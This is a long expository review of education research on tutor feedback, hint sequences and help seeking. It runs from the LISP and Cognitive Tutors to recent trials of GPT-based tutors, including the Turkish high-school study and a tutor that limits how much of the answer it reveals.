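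The tutor replied that it expected head. "I'm not sure why but I will go along with it," said RM, who then forgot about tail. When the tutor asked for tail later, RM typed it without recognizing it as part of the original plan. RM didn't stop to look over the expression and understand how it worked until most of it was on the screen. RM then solved several similar problems without error. A less reflective student could have finished the problem by typing whatever the tutor asked for.

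These results seem to conflict with the five-lesson study, where students who waited for feedback scored no better than those who got it at once. The difference may lie in what each test measured. Schooler and Anderson let participants keep trying until they solved each problem, and counted all their errors, including those they fixed themselves. A test scored only by the percentage of correct answers might miss a weakness in finding errors. Still, the three experiments had a few dozen participants each and all used a small set of LISP functions, so they can't establish how large the effect is in a whole course.

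Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. A 1988 review by Kulik and Kulik found that immediate feedback does not always improve learning. In a 1985 experiment with an adventure game, Lewis and Anderson found that players with immediate feedback chose better moves, while those with delayed feedback were better at detecting errors.

Anderson and two colleagues later suggested why immediate feedback had helped more in the game than in LISP. The players never saw the whole solution and had to piece together a sequence of moves from memory, whereas LISP students had a finished program to study. A long chat with a general assistant may be more like the game, because the correct lines are scattered among questions, hints and failed attempts. If students learn mainly from finished solutions, having them write out the whole solution at the end would help.

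### Letting students catch their own mistakes

In 2005, Mathan and Koedinger argued that researchers were paying too much attention to the timing of feedback. Advocates of delayed feedback wanted students to practice finding their own errors. Mathan and Koedinger agreed with the goal but thought delay was the wrong way to reach it. They proposed changing the tutor's model of good performance from the usual expert who makes no mistakes to an "intelligent novice", who makes some reasonable mistakes but notices and fixes them.

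They tested this idea with a tutor for spreadsheet formulas. Suppose a student has to calculate several workers' pay. The hourly wage, $20, is in cell B1, and the first two workers' hours, 10 and 8, are in A2 and A3. In B2 the student enters =A2*B1, which correctly gives $200. But when the student copies the formula down a row, the spreadsheet changes it to =A3*B2, which multiplies the second worker's hours by the first worker's pay and gives $1,600 instead of $160. The student should have written =A2*B$1, because the dollar sign stops the row number from changing.

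An ordinary model-tracing tutor would reject =A2*B1 at once, although the formula gives the right answer in its own row. The intelligent-novice tutor lets the student copy it and see the absurd result. If the student misses the problem, the tutor guides them to find and correct the error. Students who used this version learned more than students whose tutor corrected errors immediately.

Unlike the other version, the intelligent-novice version gave students a chance to notice the error and guidance in tracing it to its cause. The comparison shows that a tutor can teach students to find errors without leaving them to struggle alone, but it can't show how much the chance and the guidance each contributed.

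This approach suits subjects in which a mistake soon produces a visibly wrong result. A program crashes, a spreadsheet shows an impossible wage, or a wrong value for x fails when an algebra student puts it back into the equation. An assistant could ask the student to do such a check before pointing out the error. A history essay has no such check, so a student who misreads a source may never notice unless someone says so.

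### What to say about an error

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether explanations of errors help. One group of LISP students received explanations, while another learned only that a step was wrong. During practice, students who got explanations made errors on 15 percent of steps instead of 22 percent, and fixed 65 percent of their errors on the next attempt instead of 38 percent. But they did not score higher afterward. The two groups averaged 90 and 91 percent on a quiz right after the exercises, and on the final exam the group with explanations averaged 76 percent and the other 80 percent. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

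In a 1986 study of the geometry tutor, McKendree also found that explanatory messages sped up students' work but had no lasting benefit. McKendree then rewrote the messages to fit the problems more closely, and in a second study they improved both progress through the tutor and final achievement. *Effective Feedback Content for Tutoring Complex Skills*, McKendree's 1990 article, reports that messages about the goals of a proof worked better than messages that explained the reason for an error or simply said that the step was wrong.

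A student's goal in geometry might be to prove two triangles congruent in order to show that their matching sides are equal. Suppose the student tries to justify a step with a theorem that doesn't apply. A message about the reason for the error would explain why the theorem doesn't fit, while a message about the goal would say what the student needs to establish next, which the student can use to choose a better step. In the algebra example, a message about the goal would tell a student who typed 5x = 20 to get the term with x by itself.

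The amount of practice may be why explanations raised final scores in geometry but not in LISP. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high standard, so explanations mainly affected how quickly they got there. The geometry students worked through a fixed set of problems, and some students who didn't get useful messages still had misunderstandings at the end. Explanations are therefore probably most useful when practice time is short, as it usually is for someone who asks an assistant about one homework problem.

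Telling students only that an answer is wrong can work badly when guessing is easy. The Hechinger Report describes a meta-analysis of computer-based feedback, led by Van der Kleij, which found this kind the least effective. In some cases, students who got it scored lower than students who got no feedback. The researchers explain that students tend to click on another answer without thinking, and keep clicking until the computer accepts one. A LISP student who learns that a symbol is wrong has many more possibilities to choose from, which may be why this feedback did less harm there.

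Kumar found a related problem in six semesters of data from two tutors for programming loops. Both tutors flagged errors and let students revise their answers. When a concept was unfamiliar, students who could make more revisions solved fewer problems and learned less. Once they knew the concept better, the extra revisions did no harm. This suggests that "try again" mainly helps students who know enough to work out what to change. Beginners need the tutor to add information. The next section discusses how much the tutor should reveal, a question known as the assistance dilemma.

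Longer error messages are not necessarily better. Lewis compared short messages in the algebra tutor with longer ones in more natural English. Students did slightly better with the short ones, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Anderson and colleagues remark that designers are tempted to write at length to make a tutor seem intelligent, while students want to get on with the problem. Language models produce long explanations easily, so their developers face the same temptation.

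### When the tutor's judgment is wrong

In all of these experiments, the tutor could judge a student's work reliably. Later versions of the LISP tutor ran any program they did not recognize on a set of test cases and accepted it if it worked. Only about 5 percent of these programs worked, so the tutor would rarely have been wrong if it had rejected them all.

The tutor's feedback also reflected the purpose of each exercise. In Anderson and colleagues' sample session with the counting program, the student enters an initial value that would be right for counting up. The tutor redirects the student because the exercise is meant for practicing counting down. A general assistant given only the student's code might reasonably accept the value, or might correct a choice that no teacher would object to.

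Students seem likely to obey a mistaken correction. In the 1990 experiment, students using the error-flagging version knew that flagged code might still be part of a working solution. They still fixed 58 percent of flagged errors immediately, and in the five-lesson study the figure was 80 percent. RM followed the tutor's instructions without understanding them. Those instructions were correct, but a student who trusts a tutor that much would probably follow wrong ones too.

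Many of a tutor's corrections can be wrong even when its overall accuracy is high, because most steps are correct. Students using the LISP tutor typically made errors on about 15 percent of steps. Suppose an assistant accurately judges 95 percent of both correct and incorrect steps. In 100 steps, it will catch about 14 of the 15 errors but also object to about 4 of the 85 correct steps, so almost a quarter of its corrections will be wrong.

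If a tutor judges each step with 95 percent accuracy, half of its corrections will be wrong for a student who makes errors on only 5 percent of steps. At 99 percent accuracy, the share falls to about 16 percent for this student and about 5 percent for one who makes more errors. Interrupting at every step therefore requires much higher accuracy than commenting on a finished solution already known to have the wrong answer.

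Research on feedback from language models has often not measured whether students learn from it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Feedback* (Stamper, Xiao and Hou, 2024) describes the usual method, in which a program sends the student's work to a language model, asks for feedback, and passes on the reply. Researchers had tested such systems on sets of examples or asked experts to rate the feedback, mainly for precision (how much of it is right) and coverage (how many of the student's problems it addresses). In classrooms, most had reported only how students used the system. The paper calls for controlled experiments that test students before and after they receive feedback.

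Models have improved greatly since 2024, so accuracy figures from that time are a poor guide to current assistants. The strongest models can also solve problems far harder than those in a school course, but judging a student's attempt takes more than solving the problem. The assistant also has to accept unusual methods that work, find the first wrong line rather than a later one that follows from it, and infer what the student was thinking.

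A useful measurement would therefore use real student work, including correct solutions, and report missed errors separately from false corrections. It would also score locating an error separately from explaining it, because an assistant may be right that 5x = 20 is wrong but mistaken about why the student wrote it. A language model can produce a plausible diagnosis for any error, whereas "buggy" rules come from students' real mistakes.

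An assistant can make some of its judgments more reliable by testing a student's work before commenting, as the LISP tutor did. It can run a program, substitute a value into an equation or recalculate a sum. It can also avoid guessing at the cause of an error by stating the next goal, which doesn't require knowing what the student was thinking. In McKendree's study, students learned more from messages about the goal than from messages about what had gone wrong.

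## Hints: how much of the answer to reveal

A hint can state the next goal and leave the student to find the step. It can also name the rule to use, show how the rule applies, or give the exact line to enter. Revealing more lets the student move on sooner but leaves less for the student to work out.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma. They asked how a tutor should balance giving and withholding information so that students learn the most. The dilemma extends beyond hints, since a tutor also gives information when it marks a step wrong or shows a solved example, and withholds information whenever it waits for the student to produce something.

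Giving students information prevents mistakes and saves the time they would spend on wrong approaches. Succeeding with help is also more encouraging than failing without it. But students can read a step without thinking about it, and they lose the chance to produce it themselves, which would help them remember it. In 1978, Slamecka and Graf had people either read a pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or see "rapid" with the letter "f" and come up with "fast". People remembered the words better when they had come up with them.

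Withholding information makes students pay attention and search their memory, and it lets the tutor see what they can do alone. But a student who lacks the necessary idea may never find it. That student makes errors, runs out of time, and may decide the subject is too hard.

Koedinger and Aleven reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors and found that giving students more information helped in several of them. But they caution that the students were already solving problems themselves. A Cognitive Tutor sets a problem and gives almost no information at first, then adds a little through feedback and hints while the student still does most of the work. The experiments therefore support giving some help rather than very little, but they don't show that a complete solution teaches more than a hint.

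Unlike a Cognitive Tutor, a general assistant usually starts with a complete answer, and its developer has to decide whether it should withhold some of it. The Cognitive Tutor experiments can't settle this, and Koedinger and Aleven considered the right balance between giving and withholding help an open problem.

### From a general principle to the answer

A hint sequence withholds information at first and gives more each time the student asks. Consider a problem from the eleventh-grade course at a Turkish high school: find the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The student first needs the slope of the given line. A five-level sequence for that step might read:

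1. Parallel lines have the same slope.
2. You can therefore use the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.
3. To read off the slope, rewrite the equation with y alone on one side.
4. Adding 3y to both sides gives 2x + 5 = 3y. Now divide by 3.
5. The slope is 2/3. Enter 2/3.

The first hint is a general principle that holds for any pair of parallel lines. The next hints apply the principle to this problem, name a procedure and carry out most of it, and the last is the bottom-out hint. A student who has only forgotten the principle can stop after the first hint. A student who thinks the slope is 2, a mistake the school's teachers expected, probably needs to read as far as the third.

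Even a student who reads all five hints still has to write the line's equation, y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A bottom-out hint gives away only one step, whereas a chatbot that "gives the answer" usually solves the whole problem.

Designers include bottom-out hints because a student who can't get past one step can't practice the later ones. But students don't have to read the earlier hints, and many click straight through to the last one, as the next section describes.

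### Who writes the hints

Experts wrote a sequence of hints for each production rule in a Cognitive Tutor, leaving blanks for the details of the problem. The tutor identified which rule the student needed next and filled in the blanks. One sequence could therefore serve many problems, but only in subjects where someone had already written the rules.

In 2008, Tiffany Barnes and John Stamper described the Hint Factory, which uses earlier students' work to generate hints for a tutor that teaches logic proofs. In a logic proof, the student starts with given statements and applies rules to derive new ones until reaching the conclusion. The Hint Factory records every partial proof that earlier students produced and what they did next. It then works backward from the finished proofs and scores each partial proof by how easily students completed it.

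Suppose a finished proof is worth 100 points, each step subtracts 1 point and each mistake subtracts 10. A partial proof that students reliably finished in two more steps scores 98. One that usually led to five more steps and a mistake scores about 85. A student who could move to either one gets a hint toward the first. The hints give first the statement to derive, then the rule to use, then the existing statements to apply it to. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, combines all three.

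This method saves experts a lot of writing, but the program can give a hint only if an earlier student produced the same partial proof. Its hints also show what successful students did without explaining why it worked. An expert's opening hint about parallel lines teaches students something they can use on the next problem, which "derive this statement next" does not.

A language model can write hints without production rules or old solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 participants, compared ChatGPT's help with human tutors' help in four areas of mathematics. Participants who got ChatGPT's help gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. ChatGPT's help also produced somewhat larger gains than the tutors' help, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Good hints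 evidently now take little effort to write, at least in subjects where the model can solve the problems. The experiment did not compare hints that reveal more with hints that reveal less. A later section covers *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which compares static hints with live tutoring.

### When fuller help taught more

As the previous section described, explanations of errors sped up LISP students' practice but did not raise their scores. A worked example, which shows a problem with its complete solution, gives more information than any hint or error message. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied worked examples between problems learned more efficiently than students who only solved problems. But the comparison group had no tutor, so those students could lose a lot of time on dead ends. An intelligent tutoring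 system already prevents much of that lost time, so examples have less to add.

Two studies tested whether worked examples help students who already have a tutor. Schwonke and colleagues (2007) added examples to a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. The tutor first showed every step of the solution, then gradually left more steps for the student, a method called fading. Students with faded examples needed less time than students who solved every problem with the ordinary tutor, and in one of two experiments they also understood the principles better. McLaren and colleagues (2006) added worked examples to a chemistry tutor and found no reliable benefit.

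Bottom-out hints may explain the chemistry result. Students who can get the answer to every step can turn any problem into a worked example, so the group without examples may have made its own. Fading may also have helped in geometry because it gave students less information as they learned. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) found that worked examples were better for beginners, but that solving problems became better as they gained experience.

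A complete solution can therefore be good teaching, especially for a beginner. In these studies, though, students also had to solve some steps or problems themselves. An assistant could likewise solve a similar problem in full and leave the assigned one to the student.

### A chatbot that answers, one that hints, and none

The best-known test of the assistance dilemma with a language model took place in the Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared a chatbot that gave answers, one that gave hints, and no chatbot.

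The researchers assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to one of three conditions. The school had placed students in these classes at random, except for honors classes, which the main analysis left out. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The conditions differed only during practice, when one group had just its textbook and notes and the other two also had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

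*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for both chatbots. "GPT Base" had the practice problem and instructions to tutor the student and do what the student asked. It typically gave the solution to anyone who asked for it. "GPT Tutor" had to ask for the student's work first and reveal as little as possible, adding more only if the student still struggled. It could reveal the next step but never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution, a list of likely mistakes and advice on responding to each, all written by teachers.

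The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| | No chatbot | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any chatbot available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, yet its students did no better on the exam than those who had practiced with a textbook. Hints seem to have prevented the harm without helping students learn more. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done much better on the exam.

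The message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues sent it ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and got a correct answer only 51 percent of the time. Wrong answers lowered students' practice scores, even when the mistake was in simple arithmetic that a careful reader might have caught. But when GPT Base used a faulty method on a practice problem, students did not do reliably worse on the matching exam problem. The researchers conclude that students were copying solutions without studying them, and that this mattered more than the chatbot's errors.

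GPT Base's errors may still explain part of the loss. For practice problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss on the matching exam problem was 3.5 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

The comparison between the chatbots also doesn't isolate the effect of hinting. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of solutions, but it had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice as well. Measuring the effect of hinting alone would have required another chatbot with the same materials and permission to reveal them.

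GPT-4 was more than three years old by the end of 2026, and current models rarely fail at high-school mathematics. Better accuracy removes one possible source of harm, but it also gives students more reason to copy the answers.

### Later trials

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used the newer GPT-5 and gave it the correct solutions. In their first experiment, adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant then lost it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, while the others solved 73 percent.

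That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without help, while equally weak participants in the other group could pass the cutoff by using the assistant. The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on a short test that everyone took beforehand. With 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent but was still statistically reliable.

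Afterward, participants with the assistant reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while the 27 percent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. The hint users did about as well as the group that never had an assistant, much as the GPT Tutor students did in Turkey. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to make an effort, even though scores on the earlier test were similar.

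These adults were practicing a skill they had studied at school, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. They reached the final problems minutes after losing access to the assistant. The result may therefore reflect a drop in effort as much as a failure to learn.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners encouraged to work with the tool rather than let it do the work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where GPT Tutor students scored 0.18 standard deviations above GPT Base students.

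Most of the six tested something other than withholding, such as written advice to students or a requirement to take notes. In the largest success, by Hou and colleagues, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Compared with students who had only lecture slides, those who followed a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher, while those who used the assistant as they liked scored 0.09 higher. In a study by Franco and colleagues, students given written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam.

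Only one other of the six experiments changed how the tool responded. Bassner and colleagues gave programming students a 90-minute Java exercise with a tutor designed to guide them, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. Students in both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither group learned more than the students without AI. On the unaided test, the differences from the no-AI group were −0.07 standard deviations for the guiding tutor and −0.01 for ChatGPT. This is the closest later test of the Turkish result, and it found no sign that ChatGPT harmed learning or that the guiding tutor protected it. The analysis covered only 275 of the 452 students who started the experiment, so it is not decisive either.

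Withholding help can also deny it to students who would have used it well. Fischer and colleagues gave 334 university students in Berlin two textbook excerpts on microeconomics. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students who had only the textbook. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

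Ordinary chatbots don't usually reduce learning in these trials. When Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments that compared students with and without AI, the AI groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on unaided tests. In their own trial, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test right afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later.

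The kind of task may explain why these students gained while the Turkish students lost. Students can learn facts and ideas from a clear explanation, but they need practice to learn a procedure, and a finished solution takes that practice away.

How students used the assistant probably mattered too. In the essay trial, 61 percent of those who used AI had it only explain or comment, and 9 percent had it only do the work for them. Those 9 percent handed in much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. They were only a handful of students, and they had chosen to work that way, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

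The same concern appears in data from ordinary schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and links generative AI to students spending less time on math problems and learning less from them. The analysis relies on differences in how easily AI could do a problem and whether anyone was supervising the student, because nobody assigned students to use or avoid AI.

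### What an assistant reveals by default

At least one AI assistant hardly varied how much help it gave. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025, where students could use a chatbot for their programming assignments. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

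The researchers sorted 14,637 replies into five levels of help. In 55.2 percent of them, the assistant gave a complete solution that the student could use directly. In another 40.3 percent, it explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Only 2.0 percent asked the student to reason or try something, and 0.3 percent, or 43 replies, gave a hint, such as the location of an error. The rest contained no real help with the task.

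These figures probably understate how often the assistant gave solutions. A language model sorted the replies, and in a check of 300 it labeled 57 solutions as explanations but made the opposite mistake only 9 times.

Of the two common kinds of reply, solutions were most often followed by another request for the assistant to write something, and explanations by a question about a concept. The explanations may have prompted those questions, but students who were already curious may also have been more likely to get explanations.

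The average level of help barely predicted students' scores on three exams they took without the assistant. Their earlier scores and the kinds of messages they sent explained between 12 and 30 percent of the variation in exam scores. Adding the average level of help explained only 1 or 2 percentage points more. None of these increases was statistically reliable, and the relationship between help and exam scores changed direction on the third exam.

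This is weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter, because nearly every student got a lot of it. The data included only 43 hints, so the researchers couldn't compare students who mostly got hints with students who mostly got solutions. The figures also come from one course and a small model from 2024, so current assistants may behave differently. But they show that an assistant told to be helpful, with no mention of teaching, can give almost no hints.

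### A hint ladder outside the model's control

A developer can ask a model to hint before it answers, as Bastani and colleagues did. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that instructions alone are unreliable when a frustrated student keeps demanding the solution. Pisan built a tutor for two university courses on data structures in which a separate program limits how much the model may reveal. The limit is a rung on this ladder:

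| Rung | Help at this level |
|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement only |
| H1 | The problem put in other words |
| H2 | The name of the idea to use, or where the course materials cover it |
| H3 | A question that leads toward the next step |
| H4 | A description of the method, with no code |
| H5 | A similar problem solved in full |
| H6 | An outline of the program that omits its key lines |
| H7 | The complete solution |

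Before each reply, the program sets the most revealing level of hint the model may give. It bases this limit mainly on a record of what the student has mastered. It never reads the student's message, so the student can't raise the limit by arguing. Students who have mastered less can get more help, which fits the finding that worked examples suit beginners. A student who shows faulty code can always get at least a description in words. During an exam the limit drops almost to zero, and only the instructor can unlock full solutions.

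The language model then writes a reply within the limit. Another program removes any solution code it detects. In risky situations, such as when the student has tried to trick the tutor, a second language model checks the draft and can send it back for revision.

Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students, some who honestly needed help and others who tried to extract the answer. In the first run, only about 77 percent of replies to the difficult students stayed within the limit. The checking model also sent back 43 percent of the replies to honest requests. Some had exceeded a limit too low to allow a useful hint, and others had cited course material the tutor invented.

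As Pisan fixed these problems, subtler ones appeared. At first the model leaked fragments of code. Later it wrote no code but still gave away the whole correction by naming the exact bug, for instance by telling the student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than". In the final run, every reply to the difficult students stayed within the limit and no reply to an honest request needed revision. Each run had only about two dozen messages, so real students may well find other ways around the limits.

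The tests show that software can make a language model follow an order of hints much more reliably, but no real students took part, so whether the order is good for learning remains untested. The ladder is stricter than a Cognitive Tutor, whose bottom-out hint eventually gives a stuck student the missing step. With Pisan's tutor, a student who can't work out a key line may never see it unless the instructor unlocks full solutions.

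A general assistant could adopt the ladder of hints more easily than the method of setting the limit. Pisan's program relies on a list of 136 linked learning goals and a record of each student's progress through them. An assistant that meets a student for the first time has neither. It can start with a small hint and reveal more if the student struggles, but it has little basis for choosing which hint to start with.

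Pisan plans a trial that would compare no tutor, the restricted tutor, and the same tutor with full explanations unlocked. Students would take a test without the tutor two weeks after finishing a unit. Because both versions of the tutor would use the same course materials, the trial could isolate the effect of withholding explanations, which the Turkish trial could not.

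## Asking for help: whether the learner or the tutor decides

Most designers let the student choose when to start a sequence of hints. The student clicked a button for the first hint and again for each one after it. Hints that appear only when the student asks are called on-demand hints.

Designers had practical reasons for this choice. Razzaq and Heffernan point out in *Hints* that a tutor has trouble knowing why a student made an error. The student may know the skill and have slipped, may hold a misconception, or may never have learned the background, and each case calls for different help. Designers also wanted students to work things out for themselves. In 1982, Burton and Brown wrote that a computer coach that tells a student something is "robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself".

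On-demand hints work only if students notice when they are stuck, ask for a hint, and read it. Logs from the Geometry Tutor, one of the Cognitive Tutors, showed that many students did not.

### What students did with the hint button

Students using the Geometry Tutor viewed 68 percent of the hint levels before the last for less than a second, too briefly to read them. They were clicking through to the final, "bottom-out" hint. Researchers call it "help abuse" when students use help to avoid thinking.

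In the same logs, students also showed the opposite problem, help avoidance, which means not using help when it is needed. After three errors on a step, they asked for a hint only 34 percent of the time.

*Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, lists beliefs that could produce both habits. Some students think only weak people ask for help, or that making an error is better than asking for a hint. Others assume they have achieved the goal once they get the right answer, so they have little reason to read a hint that doesn't give the answer. Razzaq and Heffernan add that guessing can be quicker than reading a hint, especially on multiple-choice questions, and that students may fear the software will penalize them for asking.

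### Teaching students to ask for help

Roll and colleagues wanted to teach help seeking as a skill that students could use outside the tutor. They decided not to block bad habits with measures such as a forced wait before the next hint, because they expected the benefit to end when students stopped using the tutor.

Their Help Tutor ran alongside the Geometry Tutor and applied model tracing to help seeking, comparing each student action with about 80 rules for good and bad ways to use help. Under these rules, students should generally try a familiar step, ask for a hint on an unfamiliar one, and take time to read the hint. If a student rushed through the hints or kept guessing, the Help Tutor immediately displayed a message recommending a better action.

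Roll and colleagues tested the Help Tutor in two classroom studies, with 60 students in 2005 and 84 in 2006. A comparison group in each study used the ordinary Geometry Tutor. The second study added a short lesson on seeking help, with a video of good and bad examples, and sessions in which students judged their own skills before practicing them.

In the first study, the Help Tutor classified 17 percent of students' actions as help-seeking errors. Students who made more of these errors improved less from the geometry pretest to the posttest (a correlation of −0.42). The tutor's rules therefore seemed to identify behavior that mattered for learning.

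Students did use hints better, though the changes became reliable only after long use. They made fewer help-seeking errors, asked for fewer bottom-out hints and spent longer reading. In the second study, the improvement continued after students stopped using the Help Tutor. Over the next month, when everyone used the ordinary Geometry Tutor, students who had received the training spent an average of 12 seconds on a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds for the others.

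But the trained students learned no more geometry than the comparison group. Roll and colleagues describe the test scores as a "virtual tie" in all three units taught. The new habits did not carry over to paper either. Trained students used the optional hints on some test questions no better than the comparison group, even though those in the second study gave better answers to questions about when to ask for help.

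Roll and colleagues consider several explanations:

- The rules may have targeted the wrong actions. The negative correlation with learning counts against this.
- The improvement may have been too small to affect learning. In that case, though, they would have expected at least a slight trend in the scores.
- Poor help seeking may be a symptom of not caring about geometry. Uninterested students would misuse hints and also learn little, which would produce the correlation even if the misuse itself did no harm.
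- Students may not have known how to learn from a hint. The Help Tutor could check that a student spent long enough on a hint, but not what the student did with it.

Roll and colleagues find some support for the last explanation in earlier experiments, where changes that made students reflect on the help they received often improved learning. The third is also plausible, and it is a reason for caution when interpreting chat logs. A student who keeps asking an assistant for answers may well be learning little, but stopping the requests won't necessarily make the student learn more.

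### When asking for help paid off

Another possibility is that some of the advice was wrong. In 2014, Roll and colleagues analyzed how students' choices on one step related to their performance on later steps that needed the same skill. Asking for help was associated with better performance when students had a medium level of skill. When their skill was low or high, they did better after trying the step without help.

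It makes sense that a skilled student gains little from a hint. The result for low-skill students is more surprising, because the Help Tutor's rules sent students straight to the hints when a step was unfamiliar. Perhaps low-skill students knew too little to understand a hint, whereas a failed attempt at least showed them what they were missing. However, the students chose whether to ask for help, so those who made an attempt may have been more determined.

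Other evidence suggests that weaker students benefit from help even when they don't ask for it. Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, cite a 2001 study by Arroyo and colleagues in which unrequested hints could improve learning for students with little prior knowledge. Their own earlier work with a logic tutor found the same. Among students with more prior knowledge, those who used more of the unrequested hints tended to score lower, though not reliably.

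These findings only partly conflict with the 2014 analysis. A low pretest score reflects a student's general preparation, while Roll and colleagues looked at skill on a particular kind of step. The help also differed, since the logic tutor gave students a specific statement to derive, which a beginner can use more easily than a general principle of geometry.

Help abuse isn't always harmful. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that clicking through to the bottom-out hint may be the easiest way for a student who needs a worked example to get one. If the student then works out why the answer is right, the clicking was useful. A log of the clicks alone wouldn't distinguish this student from one who copied the answer and moved on.

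The number of errors also depends on how designers define an error. According to Razzaq and Heffernan, a 2004 study by Aleven and colleagues classed 72 percent of students' actions as unproductive help seeking, far more than the 17 percent that the Help Tutor flagged a year later. Students probably did not change that much in a year. When there is so much disagreement about which requests are bad, a general assistant has little basis for scolding a user who asks for an answer.

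### Hints that students did not request

A tutor can also give hints unprompted instead of teaching students when to ask for them. In 2010, Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints on request with automatic hints after every error in ASSISTments, a mathematics homework platform. Eighth graders worked on two algebra topics, one with each kind of hint. The researchers randomized the order of the topics and which kind of hint went with each. Students took a four-problem test without feedback before and after each topic.

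Among the 61 students who finished both topics, scores rose by an average of 14 percentage points with on-demand hints and 4 points with automatic ones, an effect size of 0.35. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was estimated imprecisely, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74.

The advantage of hints on request came from students who asked for many of them. Those who asked for few did about equally well with requested or automatic hints. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that the frequent askers knew when a hint would be useful and found the automatic ones distracting, while some of the others may have been avoiding help and benefited from getting it anyway.

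The experiment fit into one class period, with four practice problems per topic. Students had used on-demand hints all year, so the automatic ones were unfamiliar and perhaps confusing. Using errors to trigger hints was also crude, because the tutor gave the same hint to a student who had made a careless mistake as to one who didn't understand the problem.

Maniktala and colleagues tried a more selective trigger for help in Deep Thought, a tutor for logic proofs. A student can make only valid moves and still get no closer to a proof, so they couldn't rely on errors to show who needed help. Instead, they looked at how long each step took and whether it led toward a short proof.

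To judge the second, they extended the Hint Factory, which scores each partial proof by what earlier students did next. They first scored the finished proofs by length, giving 100 points to the shortest and 80 to one of median length. If the shortest has four steps and the median is eight, each extra step costs 5 points, so a five-step proof scores 95. They then worked backward to the partial proofs with this formula:

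Q(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) × Q(s′)

Here Q(s) is the score of partial proof s, and R(s) is the reward or penalty for s itself. P(s′ | s) is the share of earlier students at s who went next to s′, and the sum covers every s′ they reached. The discount factor γ controls how much later results count. A partial proof scores well if the students who reached it usually went on to finish a short proof. A step counts as efficient if the resulting partial proof scores at least as high as the start of the problem.

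The researchers treated a single quick, inefficient step as a reasonable guess. They judged that a student needed help after a second one in a row, or after an inefficient step that took longer than 75 percent of steps on that problem. An efficient step never counted as a sign of trouble, however long it took. By this definition, students in earlier semesters had needed help on about a quarter of their steps.

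The researchers then trained a program, the HelpNeed predictor, to forecast at the start of each step whether the student would need help. When it forecast that they would, the tutor showed them a statement to derive next. The student still had to work out which rule and which earlier statements would produce it.

In the fall of 2019, 111 students in a university mathematics course completed the tutor as homework. All of them could ask for hints, and 66 also received predicted hints. On five harder proofs, which they did without hints, the students who had received predicted hints took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 minutes for the others. Their proofs were also shorter, but this difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the chance of a result in the opposite direction. The two groups applied the rules of logic with about the same accuracy.

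The students with predicted hints also used the hint button less. When they did ask, they had typically spent 44 seconds on the step, compared with 21 seconds for the others.

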